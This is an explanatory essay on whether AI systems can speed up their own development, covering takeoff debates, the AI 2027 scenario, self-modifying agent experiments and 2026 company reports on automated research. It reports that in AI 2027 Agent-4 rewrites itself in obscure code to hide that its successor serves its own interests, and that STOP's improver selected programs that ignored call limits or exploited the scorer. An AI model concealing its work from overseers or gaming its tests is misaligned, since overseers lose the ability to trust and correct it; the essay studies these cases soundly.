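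Chimpanzees are a serious challenge to Christiano's view, because they seem only slightly worse than humans and yet have almost no technology. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to space travel. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it could miss a simple change that would have made them much better at it. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes early. His answer explains the chimpanzees well enough, but companies can also miss a simple change that nobody has thought of.

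Even steady progress can have sudden effects. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only roughly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a better score on some test, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes.

### Delegating part of the work

When GPT-4 was a leading model, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that AI research would be automated gradually. She pointed out that researchers were already giving some of their work to language models, and one she knew put off coding for six hours when ChatGPT was down. She thought popular accounts of the intelligence explosion were too all-or-nothing because they suggested two separate phases. In the first, people do all the AI research and progress is fairly predictable. In the second, a superintelligent machine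 does all of it, and years of progress may take days or weeks.

She described a series of rounds instead. Researchers delegate whatever they usefully can to the current models, which makes the next generation somewhat easier to build. That generation can handle harder tasks, so researchers delegate more to it and the one after arrives sooner. If nothing interrupts the process, AI systems eventually do all the work, but research has already sped up a great deal by then.

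Automating part of a research project can speed up the whole, but the remaining work limits the gain. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 per cent of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days instead of 80, and the rest still takes 20. The project takes 28 days, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, a fivefold speed-up.

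The same calculation gives these results for other cases:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

The table supports Cotra's view that research would speed up well before full automation. But when AI is very fast, most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few per cent of the work. If AI systems took over those final tasks within a few months of each other, research could quickly go from five times its old speed to many times that. How gradual the speed-up is depends on how long the hardest tasks take to automate.

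The calculation assumes that each part of the project has to wait for the one before. In practice, people could spend all their time on the remaining 20 per cent while AI worked on other projects, which would bring the overall speed-up closer to five. But the slow part may include waiting for experiments to finish, which extra researchers can't shorten.

### How an automated workforce would grow

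Once AI can do every part of the research, the process would work roughly like this:

1. A company trains a model that can do AI research at the level of a human expert.
2. It runs many copies of the model at once.
3. The copies propose changes to the design, data or training method, write the code, run experiments and keep what works.
4. The company uses the findings to build a successor that does better research or needs less computation for the same research.
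5. The same chips can now run a larger or more capable workforce, which builds the next successor.

The second step is possible because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimated that a company that has just trained a leading model could use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

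Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate the size of the workforce in another way. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's chips for running models can produce about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues treat this as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

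This estimate depends heavily on the second number, which measures how much the models wrote in a day, not how much an AI would have to write to match a day of expert work. It also assumes that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models, leaving none for customers. Chan and colleagues say their main assumption is that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

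AI might at first cost far more than human experts for the same research. Forethought considers a case where AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to do as much useful work as a human expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand people. But the advantage of running many copies might grow quickly as prices fall. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. At those rates, a cost that was a thousand times too high would become reasonable in one to three years.

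Eth and Davidson use a toy example to show how the workforce would grow. The available chips can at first run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computation a researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Later ideas are harder to find. If the next halving takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later halving takes less time than the one before. If it takes six, they need three months, and each later halving takes more time.

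The workforce grows in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Chan and colleagues think the evidence favours acceleration, though they call it preliminary and sometimes mixed. The example also leaves out a large part of real progress, because its researchers become cheaper but not more capable. Eth and Davidson believe new abilities matter much more than lower costs.

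Past technologies have had similar loops. Better chips run better chip-design software, for instance, but people still have to do much of the design and build the factories. Chan and colleagues think a loop in AI software could be stronger because AI would do a growing share of the work, and because a company can start using an improved model almost immediately. Once research was fully automated, even today's rate of efficiency gains would make the AI research workforce 100 times larger within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

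### AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, gives dates and numbers for this progression. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. Each stage includes an estimate of how much faster the company improves its algorithms than it would without AI. A figure of 1.5 means that the company makes in one week the progress that would otherwise take a week and a half.

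| Date in the scenario | AI system | How OpenBrain uses it | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | It helps human researchers, mostly with code | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Each researcher manages a team of AIs that are nearly as good as the best human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 copies do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed | 4 times |
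| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 copies do most of the research, with some guidance from people | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 copies, each better at AI research than any human, think about 50 times as fast as people | 50 times |

In March, when automation is still partial, OpenBrain gains an enormous number of coders, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. People still have to choose which experiments are worth running, and the experiments still take time. By the earlier calculation, a fourfold speed-up from almost unlimited coding would mean that coding had taken up about three-quarters of the time.

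OpenBrain then uses its automated coders to create training tasks for the skills Agent-3 lacks, such as judgement about what to research. By June, some of the human researchers' best ideas are ones the AIs tested weeks earlier. Algorithms improve ten times as fast as normal, but overall AI progress is only about five times as fast, because roughly half of it comes from additional computing power, which grows at its usual rate. In September, a shortage of chips for experiments limits the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 to a fiftyfold speed-up.

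The scenario in AI 2027 is a clear example of staged research until November 2027, when Agent-4 rewrites itself in the ending where OpenBrain decides to keep racing its competitors. Agent-4 has been studying how neural networks work in order to design a successor, and it comes to understand its own thinking. It then "untangles its own circuits" and rewrites much of its weights as readable code, though the code is very long and obscure. The result, Agent-5, is smarter and faster than Agent-4 and is somewhere between a neural network and an ordinary computer program.

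This is close to the self-rewriting that Yudkowsky described in 2008, but it happens only after hundreds of thousands of superhuman researchers have worked on the problem. *AI 2027* gives two reasons why Agent-4 might choose this kind of research. The research needs a lot of thought but relatively few chips, which suits a company with plenty of AI researchers and too little computing power. People would also find it hard to follow, which helps Agent-4 hide that it is building Agent-5 to serve its own interests.

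The scenario's numbers are the authors' estimates, so they illustrate the argument for staged research but are not evidence for it. The authors have also been cautious about the dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. Other team members had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best human coders was 2030.

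In July 2025, *AI 2027* revised its forecast and moved the median back by about a year and a half, though it still treated 2027 as a serious possibility. In November it added a note that 2027 had been its forecasters' single most likely year at publication, and that their medians had been somewhat later. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), released in August 2026, Lifland acknowledged that including a very strange event makes the scenario easier to criticize, since that exact event will probably never happen. The host understood the scenario to be claiming that the general shape of the trajectory was realistic, and that the rough date had also seemed realistic in 2025. Most of the acceleration in the story takes place in 2027, so events have not yet tested it.

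### Why stages need not be slow

Christiano's view is often called "slow takeoff", which is misleading because it describes growth far faster than the world economy has ever had. By his definition, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles in size over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19 per cent a year. The economy currently grows a little under 3 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years.

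Christiano made this point in a 2018 essay, in a passage headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress" that he and Yudkowsky later discussed online. If weaker systems speed up research before superintelligence exists, AI transforms the world earlier than it would if little changed until superintelligence arrived. Cotra similarly concluded that people who had imagined humans doing all the research should expect major milestones sooner once they account for AI's help.

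Hanson does not always predict slow progress either. Christiano points out that in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a society of brain emulations, Hanson seems to expect other kinds of AI to appear within a few years of the first emulations and to double their own productivity in a few weeks.

A feedback loop that is losing speed could still produce very rapid change for a while. In one of Forethought's examples, the first doubling of AI software after full automation takes a month, and each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. Five doublings still fit into about ten months, making the software around 30 times better. In AI 2027, only nine months separate the first superhuman coder from an AI that far surpasses people at every mental task. AI 2027 says the changes it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking from about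 ten weeks to five years.

Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff, by his definition, at about one in three. He expects partial automation to speed up AI research over years rather than decades, and he thinks it very unlikely that takeoff will last only weeks or that a small team will bring it about alone.

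## Whether an AI can understand and edit itself

The 2008 argument for fast self-improvement assumed an AI that could inspect its own workings and fix what was holding it back. A language model's workings are mostly weights, which training produces without any explanation of what they do. The two views of self-improvement therefore first differ on whether such a system could understand itself well enough to edit itself.

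### Why reading the code is not enough

Suppose a language model could read all the software that runs it. The same short program could run an excellent model or a useless one, depending on the weights, so a model that loses track of long documents could learn from the code how many layers it has and how much text it can take in, but probably not why it forgets. It might find a way to make the program faster, which would let it do more work for the same money, but each copy would think no better than before.

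The cause of the forgetting is somewhere in the weights, which a model can't simply read. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) mention in *Self-Adapting Language Models* that a model's weights can't feasibly be put into its own context, the text it can take in at once. The larger of the two models they used has 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Even at one token per weight, those weights would be 7,000 times too long for a million-token context.

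A longer context would not help much, because a single weight means very little without the many others it combines with. A weight can contribute to several unrelated abilities, each of which may depend on weights throughout the network. A good programmer keeps the code for memory in one place and gives it a sensible name, but training produces whatever arrangement of weights reduces errors.

A model also has no special access to its own weights. It uses them to produce every token but cannot see them, just as people cannot see the neurons they think with. To study its own network, a model would need a copy of the weights, analysis software and a series of experiments, the same things a human researcher or a different model would need.

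In 2023 a contributor to a discussion forum argued that the seed AI kind of recursive self-improvement was largely no longer relevant, because the leading systems were now large neural networks. The contributor reasoned that training finds a network by a kind of search, and the result is much less modular than ordinary software. Even with advanced tools for studying networks, it would be hard to edit one the way programmers edit a well-written program. The contributor did expect AI to help build better AI, but mostly by training successors, each of which would require a great deal of money and computation.

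The contributor, who admitted to lacking a technical grasp of machine learning, also found it suspicious that opinions had not changed more. Many people had originally expected a fast takeoff because of seed AI, and they still expected one after seed AI had come to look unlikely.

The objection is strong against an AI that improves itself by inspecting and correcting its weights, but weaker against fast takeoff in general, because staged research could also be fast. According to the post, a very capable neural network might one day take its own mind apart and reorganise it, but only well after AI had become dangerous for other reasons. A reader of a draft suggested a more modest possibility, in which AI systems rewrite the prompts and pipelines that connect models. Researchers have since built several systems that do this.

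### Agents that rewrite their scaffolds

Later in 2023, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues described an early example in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They wrote a short program, called an improver, that takes a piece of code and a function that scores the code, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. Because the improver is itself code, they could run it on itself.

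The improver *I* takes a scoring function *u*, code *s* and a language model *L*, and returns improved code *s′* = *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*). The improver's own score, *û*, is the average score, across a set of tasks, of the code it produces. In round *t*, the previous improver rewrites its own code to produce *I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*). The improver changes in every round but *L* does not, which is why Zelikman and colleagues said that STOP was not full recursive self-improvement.

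Zelikman and colleagues' main test was a puzzle about ten-digit strings of ones and zeros. A hidden rule labels each string according to whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones, and a few of the labels are wrong. The code has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the language model, average performance rose over the first few rounds. The researchers then tried an improver from the fourth round on five other problems. It did better than the original improver on all five, but the gains varied widely. The score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent on one type of logic problem and from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on an assignment problem.

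GPT-4 mostly proposed well-known search methods, such as keeping several of the best solutions and working on all of them. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral, average performance got worse from round to round, and only 12 per cent of the GPT-3.5 runs produced a gain of at least 3 per cent. GPT-3.5 sometimes failed by proposing to replace random bits of text in the code, which did little harm to a short solution but damaged the longer code of the improver.

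The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to a complete coding agent. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. A new tool for running tests might help a coding agent, for example, or it might confuse the agent, depending on the model and the task. Their system makes the change and measures what happens:

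1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few working descendants.
2. A fixed routine examines the agent's test logs and suggests one new feature.
3. The agent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent tries 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough, it gets more, and the strongest agents on one of the benchmarks try 200.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

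Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two coding benchmarks without changing the models inside the agents. On SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from public software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

The first agent could only view or overwrite a whole file. Later agents could view particular lines, replace an exact piece of text, and make several attempts at a task, using another call to a model to choose the best. On SWE-bench, the resulting agent did about as well as the best open-source agent that was designed by people and checked by others, but not as well as the best proprietary ones. Human engineers had already reached at least that level, so the experiment mainly showed that a system could reach it without them.

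Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of the gain came from self-improvement. In one version, the original agent made all the edits, so gains in coding skill could not improve later edits. This version still reached 39.0 per cent on SWE-bench. By that measure, 19 of the 30 percentage points came from an ordinary search for better agents, and 11 from letting improved agents make the edits. A version without the archive, which always worked from its latest agent, reached only 23.0 per cent, because one bad edit made every later improvement harder.

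Bad edits were common. Only 51.3 per cent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent did all the editing. A reader had warned Yudkowsky in 2008 that self-modification would produce many more dead AIs than live ones. Here the numbers were about equal, and the dead ones did no harm because the system could discard them and return to an earlier agent.

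The gains also depended on the model. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the SWE-bench agents, the evolved agent scored 59.5 per cent and the original scored 19.0 per cent. On Polyglot, where the agents had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, the evolved agent beat the original by only about one point with either of two Claude models. Much of the improvement on Polyglot probably came from working around weaknesses particular to o3-mini.

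### Changing the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the routine that decides what to change next, and the agents could not edit it. The design also assumes that an agent that gets better at its task gets better at improving itself. That is reasonable for coding, since editing an agent is a coding task, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry will not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

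A team with some of the same members removed this restriction. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the part that solves tasks and the part that makes edits into one program that could change all of itself. Its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to the earlier system's, without any routine designed for coding.

Hyperagents also improved on two tasks that are less like programming. In one, an agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The score rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an agent that people had designed. The starting score of zero exaggerates the gain, because the first agent did not give its answers in the required format. In the other task, an agent wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot, and the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The older system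 scored 0.59 and 0.348 on these tasks after people rewrote its instructions for them by hand. The differences between its scores and the hyperagents' were not statistically significant.

The most informative experiment tested whether the editing procedure had improved. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks and gave them 50 rounds, with the editing procedure held fixed, to build an agent for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The resulting agents had a median score of 0.63, while the original editing procedure produced agents with a median of 0. Transferring only the editing procedure gave 0.62, and transferring only the part that solved tasks gave 0.10.

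This is good evidence that the system had become better at improving agents. But the new agents also started from zero because their answers were badly formatted, so part of the gain may come from an editing procedure that was good at detecting and fixing this problem.

The result was less impressive in a longer experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues ran the full system for 200 rounds on the grading task and let the editing procedure change. Starting from the experienced hyperagents gave runs a head start, but they finished at 0.64, compared with 0.61 for runs that started from scratch, and the difference was not statistically significant.

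*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes systems of this kind as "fully open-ended". The experiments were more limited than that, because the model, tasks and scoring method stayed fixed. The rule for choosing which agents to develop further also stayed fixed, except in some preliminary tests. Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet established self-accelerating improvement.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes other variations. Gödel Agent changes its own code while running. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by all its descendants, which makes sense if a mediocre agent can lead to excellent ones. Live-SWE-Agent creates and revises its tools while working on a job. These systems are more flexible than STOP, but they too mainly edit the software around a model.

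### Models that train themselves

In SEAL, a method from Zweiger and colleagues, a model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. They call this list a "self-edit" and compare it to the notes a student writes before an exam. Fine-tuning on the list changes the model's weights, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

The method also teaches the model to write better notes, or self-edits. For each passage, the model writes five self-edits, and a separate copy of the model learns from each. The researchers then train the model to write more like the self-edit that led to the best answers. They did this for two rounds, with 50 passages in each.

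| What the 7-billion-weight model learned from | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before it had practised writing them | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after two rounds of practice | 47.0% |

The model therefore learned to produce training material that suited it slightly better than material from a much stronger model. Further rounds of practice helped less and less. Changing the instructions worked just as well as practice. When the researchers asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways, instead of listing what followed from it, the score was 49.4 per cent before any practice, 55.3 per cent after one round and 55.6 per cent after two.

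SEAL can also choose how its training runs. In a second experiment, a model with a billion weights had to solve visual puzzles after seeing a few examples. It chose from a menu of ways to make extra examples, such as rotating or flipping the pictures, and set the speed and length of its own training. After practice, 72.5 per cent of its choices led to a correct answer, up from 20 per cent. But the researchers used only eight test puzzles. They had picked ones they knew a model of this kind could solve with the right settings, and the model solved all eight when people chose the settings.

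Repeated edits caused a more serious problem. When Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on one passage after another, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because training changes the weights to suit new material without protecting what the model learned before. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that tests each proposed edit for forgetting and rejects the edit or reduces its size if there is too much. The gate can only check for damage after making the edit, whereas a system that understood its weights could avoid changing the ones that store something important.

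Evaluating each edit also takes a lot of computing, because it requires training and testing a whole model. In SEAL this took 30 to 45 seconds per edit, and one round of practice needed 750 evaluations, which took about six hours on two high-end chips. The method also needs questions with known answers for every passage, and these are not available for most of the text a model might learn from.

SEAL is the closest of these systems to a model that rewrites itself, because its weights change and its own output determines what it learns. But the model never reads its weights, and the process gives it no new information about what any of them do. The following table compares SEAL with the other experiments.

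| Part changed | Experiment | What stayed fixed | Main gain | Where the gain stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program that asks for improvements and picks the best | STOP, Zelikman and colleagues | GPT-4 and the scoring | 21.2% to 75.1% on the best of five new problems | Weaker models made the program worse |
| An agent's tools and working methods | Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues | The model, the tests, and the routines for choosing agents and features | 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench | On Polyglot, only about 1 point with other models |
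| Tools, working methods and the editing procedure | Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues | The model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main runs, the choice of agents | 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot | No significant advantage from earlier experience after 200 rounds |
| Weights, through self-written training material | SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues | The training algorithm and the test questions | 33.5% to 47.0% on questions about a passage | Diminishing returns after two rounds, and forgetting |

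### Trial and error as a small research process

All these systems avoid the problem of opacity by testing changes whose effects they can't predict. They make a variant, measure it and keep it if it is useful. Most machine learning research works this way too, because the method doesn't require anyone to understand why a change helps. So although a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself, it finds its changes in much the same way as staged research does.

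The resemblance is especially clear in the hyperagents, which invented their own record-keeping and produced notes much like those in a human researcher's notebook. One of them wrote code to track the scores of successive versions and kept a file of conclusions. According to this file, version 55 was the most accurate at predicting which papers a conference had accepted but rejected too many, version 64 was better balanced but slightly less accurate, and the next step should be to combine their strengths. A later entry recorded that a change had overcorrected and accuracy had fallen to 52 per cent.

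A proof in the original Gödel machine covers the machine's actual goal, as long as its axioms are right, whereas a test only covers what somebody thought to measure. Zelikman and colleagues ran into this problem when a version of their puzzle code scored over 1,000 per cent because it returned its answers in an unexpected layout, which the scoring function counted wrongly. When they didn't strictly enforce limits on how often a program could call the language model, the improver selected programs that ignored the limits, because those programs scored better.

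Testing is also slower than the process Yudkowsky had in mind, in which an AI that understood its memory could work out most of the consequences of a change before making it. Without that understanding, an AI has to run each variant, and the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to try 80 of them on SWE-bench. Changing a scaffold takes little computation compared with training a large model, so the same approach would take much longer if every variant needed its own training run. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2025 that later systems might rewrite their own training scripts, but they did not try it because of the computation and complexity involved.

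### Could interpretability bring self-rewriting back?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. If it became good enough, a model could use it to examine a copy of itself and understand the weights, which are now an unreadable list of numbers. The kind of AI that exists now could then rewrite itself.

Researchers can already find the weights that store a particular fact and alter them, so that a model answers, for example, as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. They can also find patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic strengthened one such pattern and produced a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2025 they traced some of the steps a model took to reach an answer, and found that it had picked a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it. But these methods captured only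 part of what the network was doing, even for short prompts.

None of this comes close to what a self-rewriting AI would need. Changing a stored fact is like correcting an entry in an encyclopedia, and strengthening a concept makes a model talk about it more. A model couldn't learn from either how to improve its own memory. The self-modifying systems in the table used no interpretability tools.

In a common reply to people who expect self-rewriting, one forum participant argued that AI has improved through more computing power, human research and experiments, while transparency and direct editing of models have contributed little to its abilities. The participant asked why anyone should expect that to change. Training already adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces errors, and this requires no understanding of what any weight does. An editor working by hand would have to find improvements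 that training had missed.

One answer is that interpretability has so far depended on human patience. Working out what a small part of a network does can take a person hours, and a large model has a huge number of these parts. AI systems are good at simple, repetitive work, so thousands of copies of a model could share the job of examining and adjusting its circuits. Many small corrections might add up to a large gain without a single brilliant idea. Another forum participant thought a high-quality set of interpretability tools that AI systems could use on themselves was among the most likely immediate causes of a catastrophe.

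That answer assumes that the network divides into parts that can be improved one at a time. If an ability is spread across thousands of circuits that also do other things, correcting it may damage several other abilities, so the copies would have to test their edits as *STABLE* does. Understanding the network would still help them choose which edits to test, which could greatly reduce the number of trials but not eliminate them.

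A change in design could also make self-rewriting more feasible. Automated researchers might discover a network that keeps its knowledge separate from its reasoning, or one whose parts have clear and distinct jobs. A successor built this way could edit itself much more easily than today's models can. Companies would have reason to adopt such a design only if it performed about as well as opaque ones, or if they valued transparency enough to accept a weaker model.

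Interpretability may affect AI's abilities most by improving training. If researchers discovered that a model loses information from long documents because a certain kind of circuit never develops, they could add training examples that help that circuit form instead of editing weights by hand.

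## How much AI research AI systems do now

In late 2026, AI systems at the largest AI companies write most of the code, repair failed training runs and carry out many of the experiments. People still decide what to work on and which results to trust, so the research is only partly automated. One Anthropic employee described it as "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate them". Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account of this work describes a model inspecting and editing its own weights.

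Most of the available figures come from these two companies, which are measuring products they sell. Only they have complete records of how their researchers work, so until recently outsiders had little other evidence.

### What Anthropic reports

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's Claude language models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic thinks the figure may be too low, because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because other automatic tools produce some of the remaining lines. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for his company in April, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article sceptical of the excitement about self-improvement.

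The share of code that AI writes does not measure its share of the research, because a routine test and an idea that halves the cost of training may take the same number of lines. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Such fixes are useful, but they do not necessarily speed up the development of the next model.

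Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and that nobody should expect real training runs to speed up as much. The comparison between models is more informative, and it shows that they have improved very fast at a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

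Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestions 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. But in a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. The models are getting better at spotting a bad direction, but the test does not show that they choose directions as well as people do.

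In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale ranges from AI playing no part in a task to AI working with no person involved. AI "collaborates" if it does large parts of a task under close direction, and "leads" if it can complete most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. In August it at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured.

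*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so the index relies on Claude models to judge Claude. A modest improvement can also move many similar tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time, so the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months does not mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

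### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, and OpenAI used its own measurements to decide that it had reached the goal. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

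By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Researchers who ran experiments were also running more of them per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though having more chips may explain some of the increase.

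Agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks.

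Anthropic seems to have a similar problem. An October report on work inside the company found that by August, the agents its employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. But the agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person's instructions or approval, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic* quotes an engineer who faced "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", and adding more agents does little for someone in that position.

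### What happens on whole research projects

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on complete projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

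Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors may be strict when judging other people's answers to their own questions. But the result fits what the companies report. The agents could build and run the experiments but fell short when they had to judge what the evidence showed. Chan and colleagues cite one case in which an automated system produced a paper that passed peer review, though only at a workshop attached to a major conference.

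The technology writer Ramez Naam made a different objection in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He reads the models' results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, even while scores on public benchmarks rose quickly. Chan and colleagues likewise note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. But OpenAI's data on everyday use shows success rates generally rising from January to July. Flat results on research tasks and rising success in everyday use are compatible if researchers mostly give agents the kind of work that agents can already do, and agents still cannot solve the hardest problems.

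### Whether research has become faster

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, warned that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable (METR, 2026). In a trial it ran in early 2025, open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) estimated that late-2025 tools cut task time by 18 per cent for developers from the original group and by 4 per cent for newly recruited developers, but both ranges of uncertainty included no speed-up. METR thought the true gain might be much larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most may have dropped out of the experiment.

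Survey estimates of how much AI speeds up research call for caution. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) gave a median of three times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for the value of their work, which can rise less than speed if the extra output is less important.

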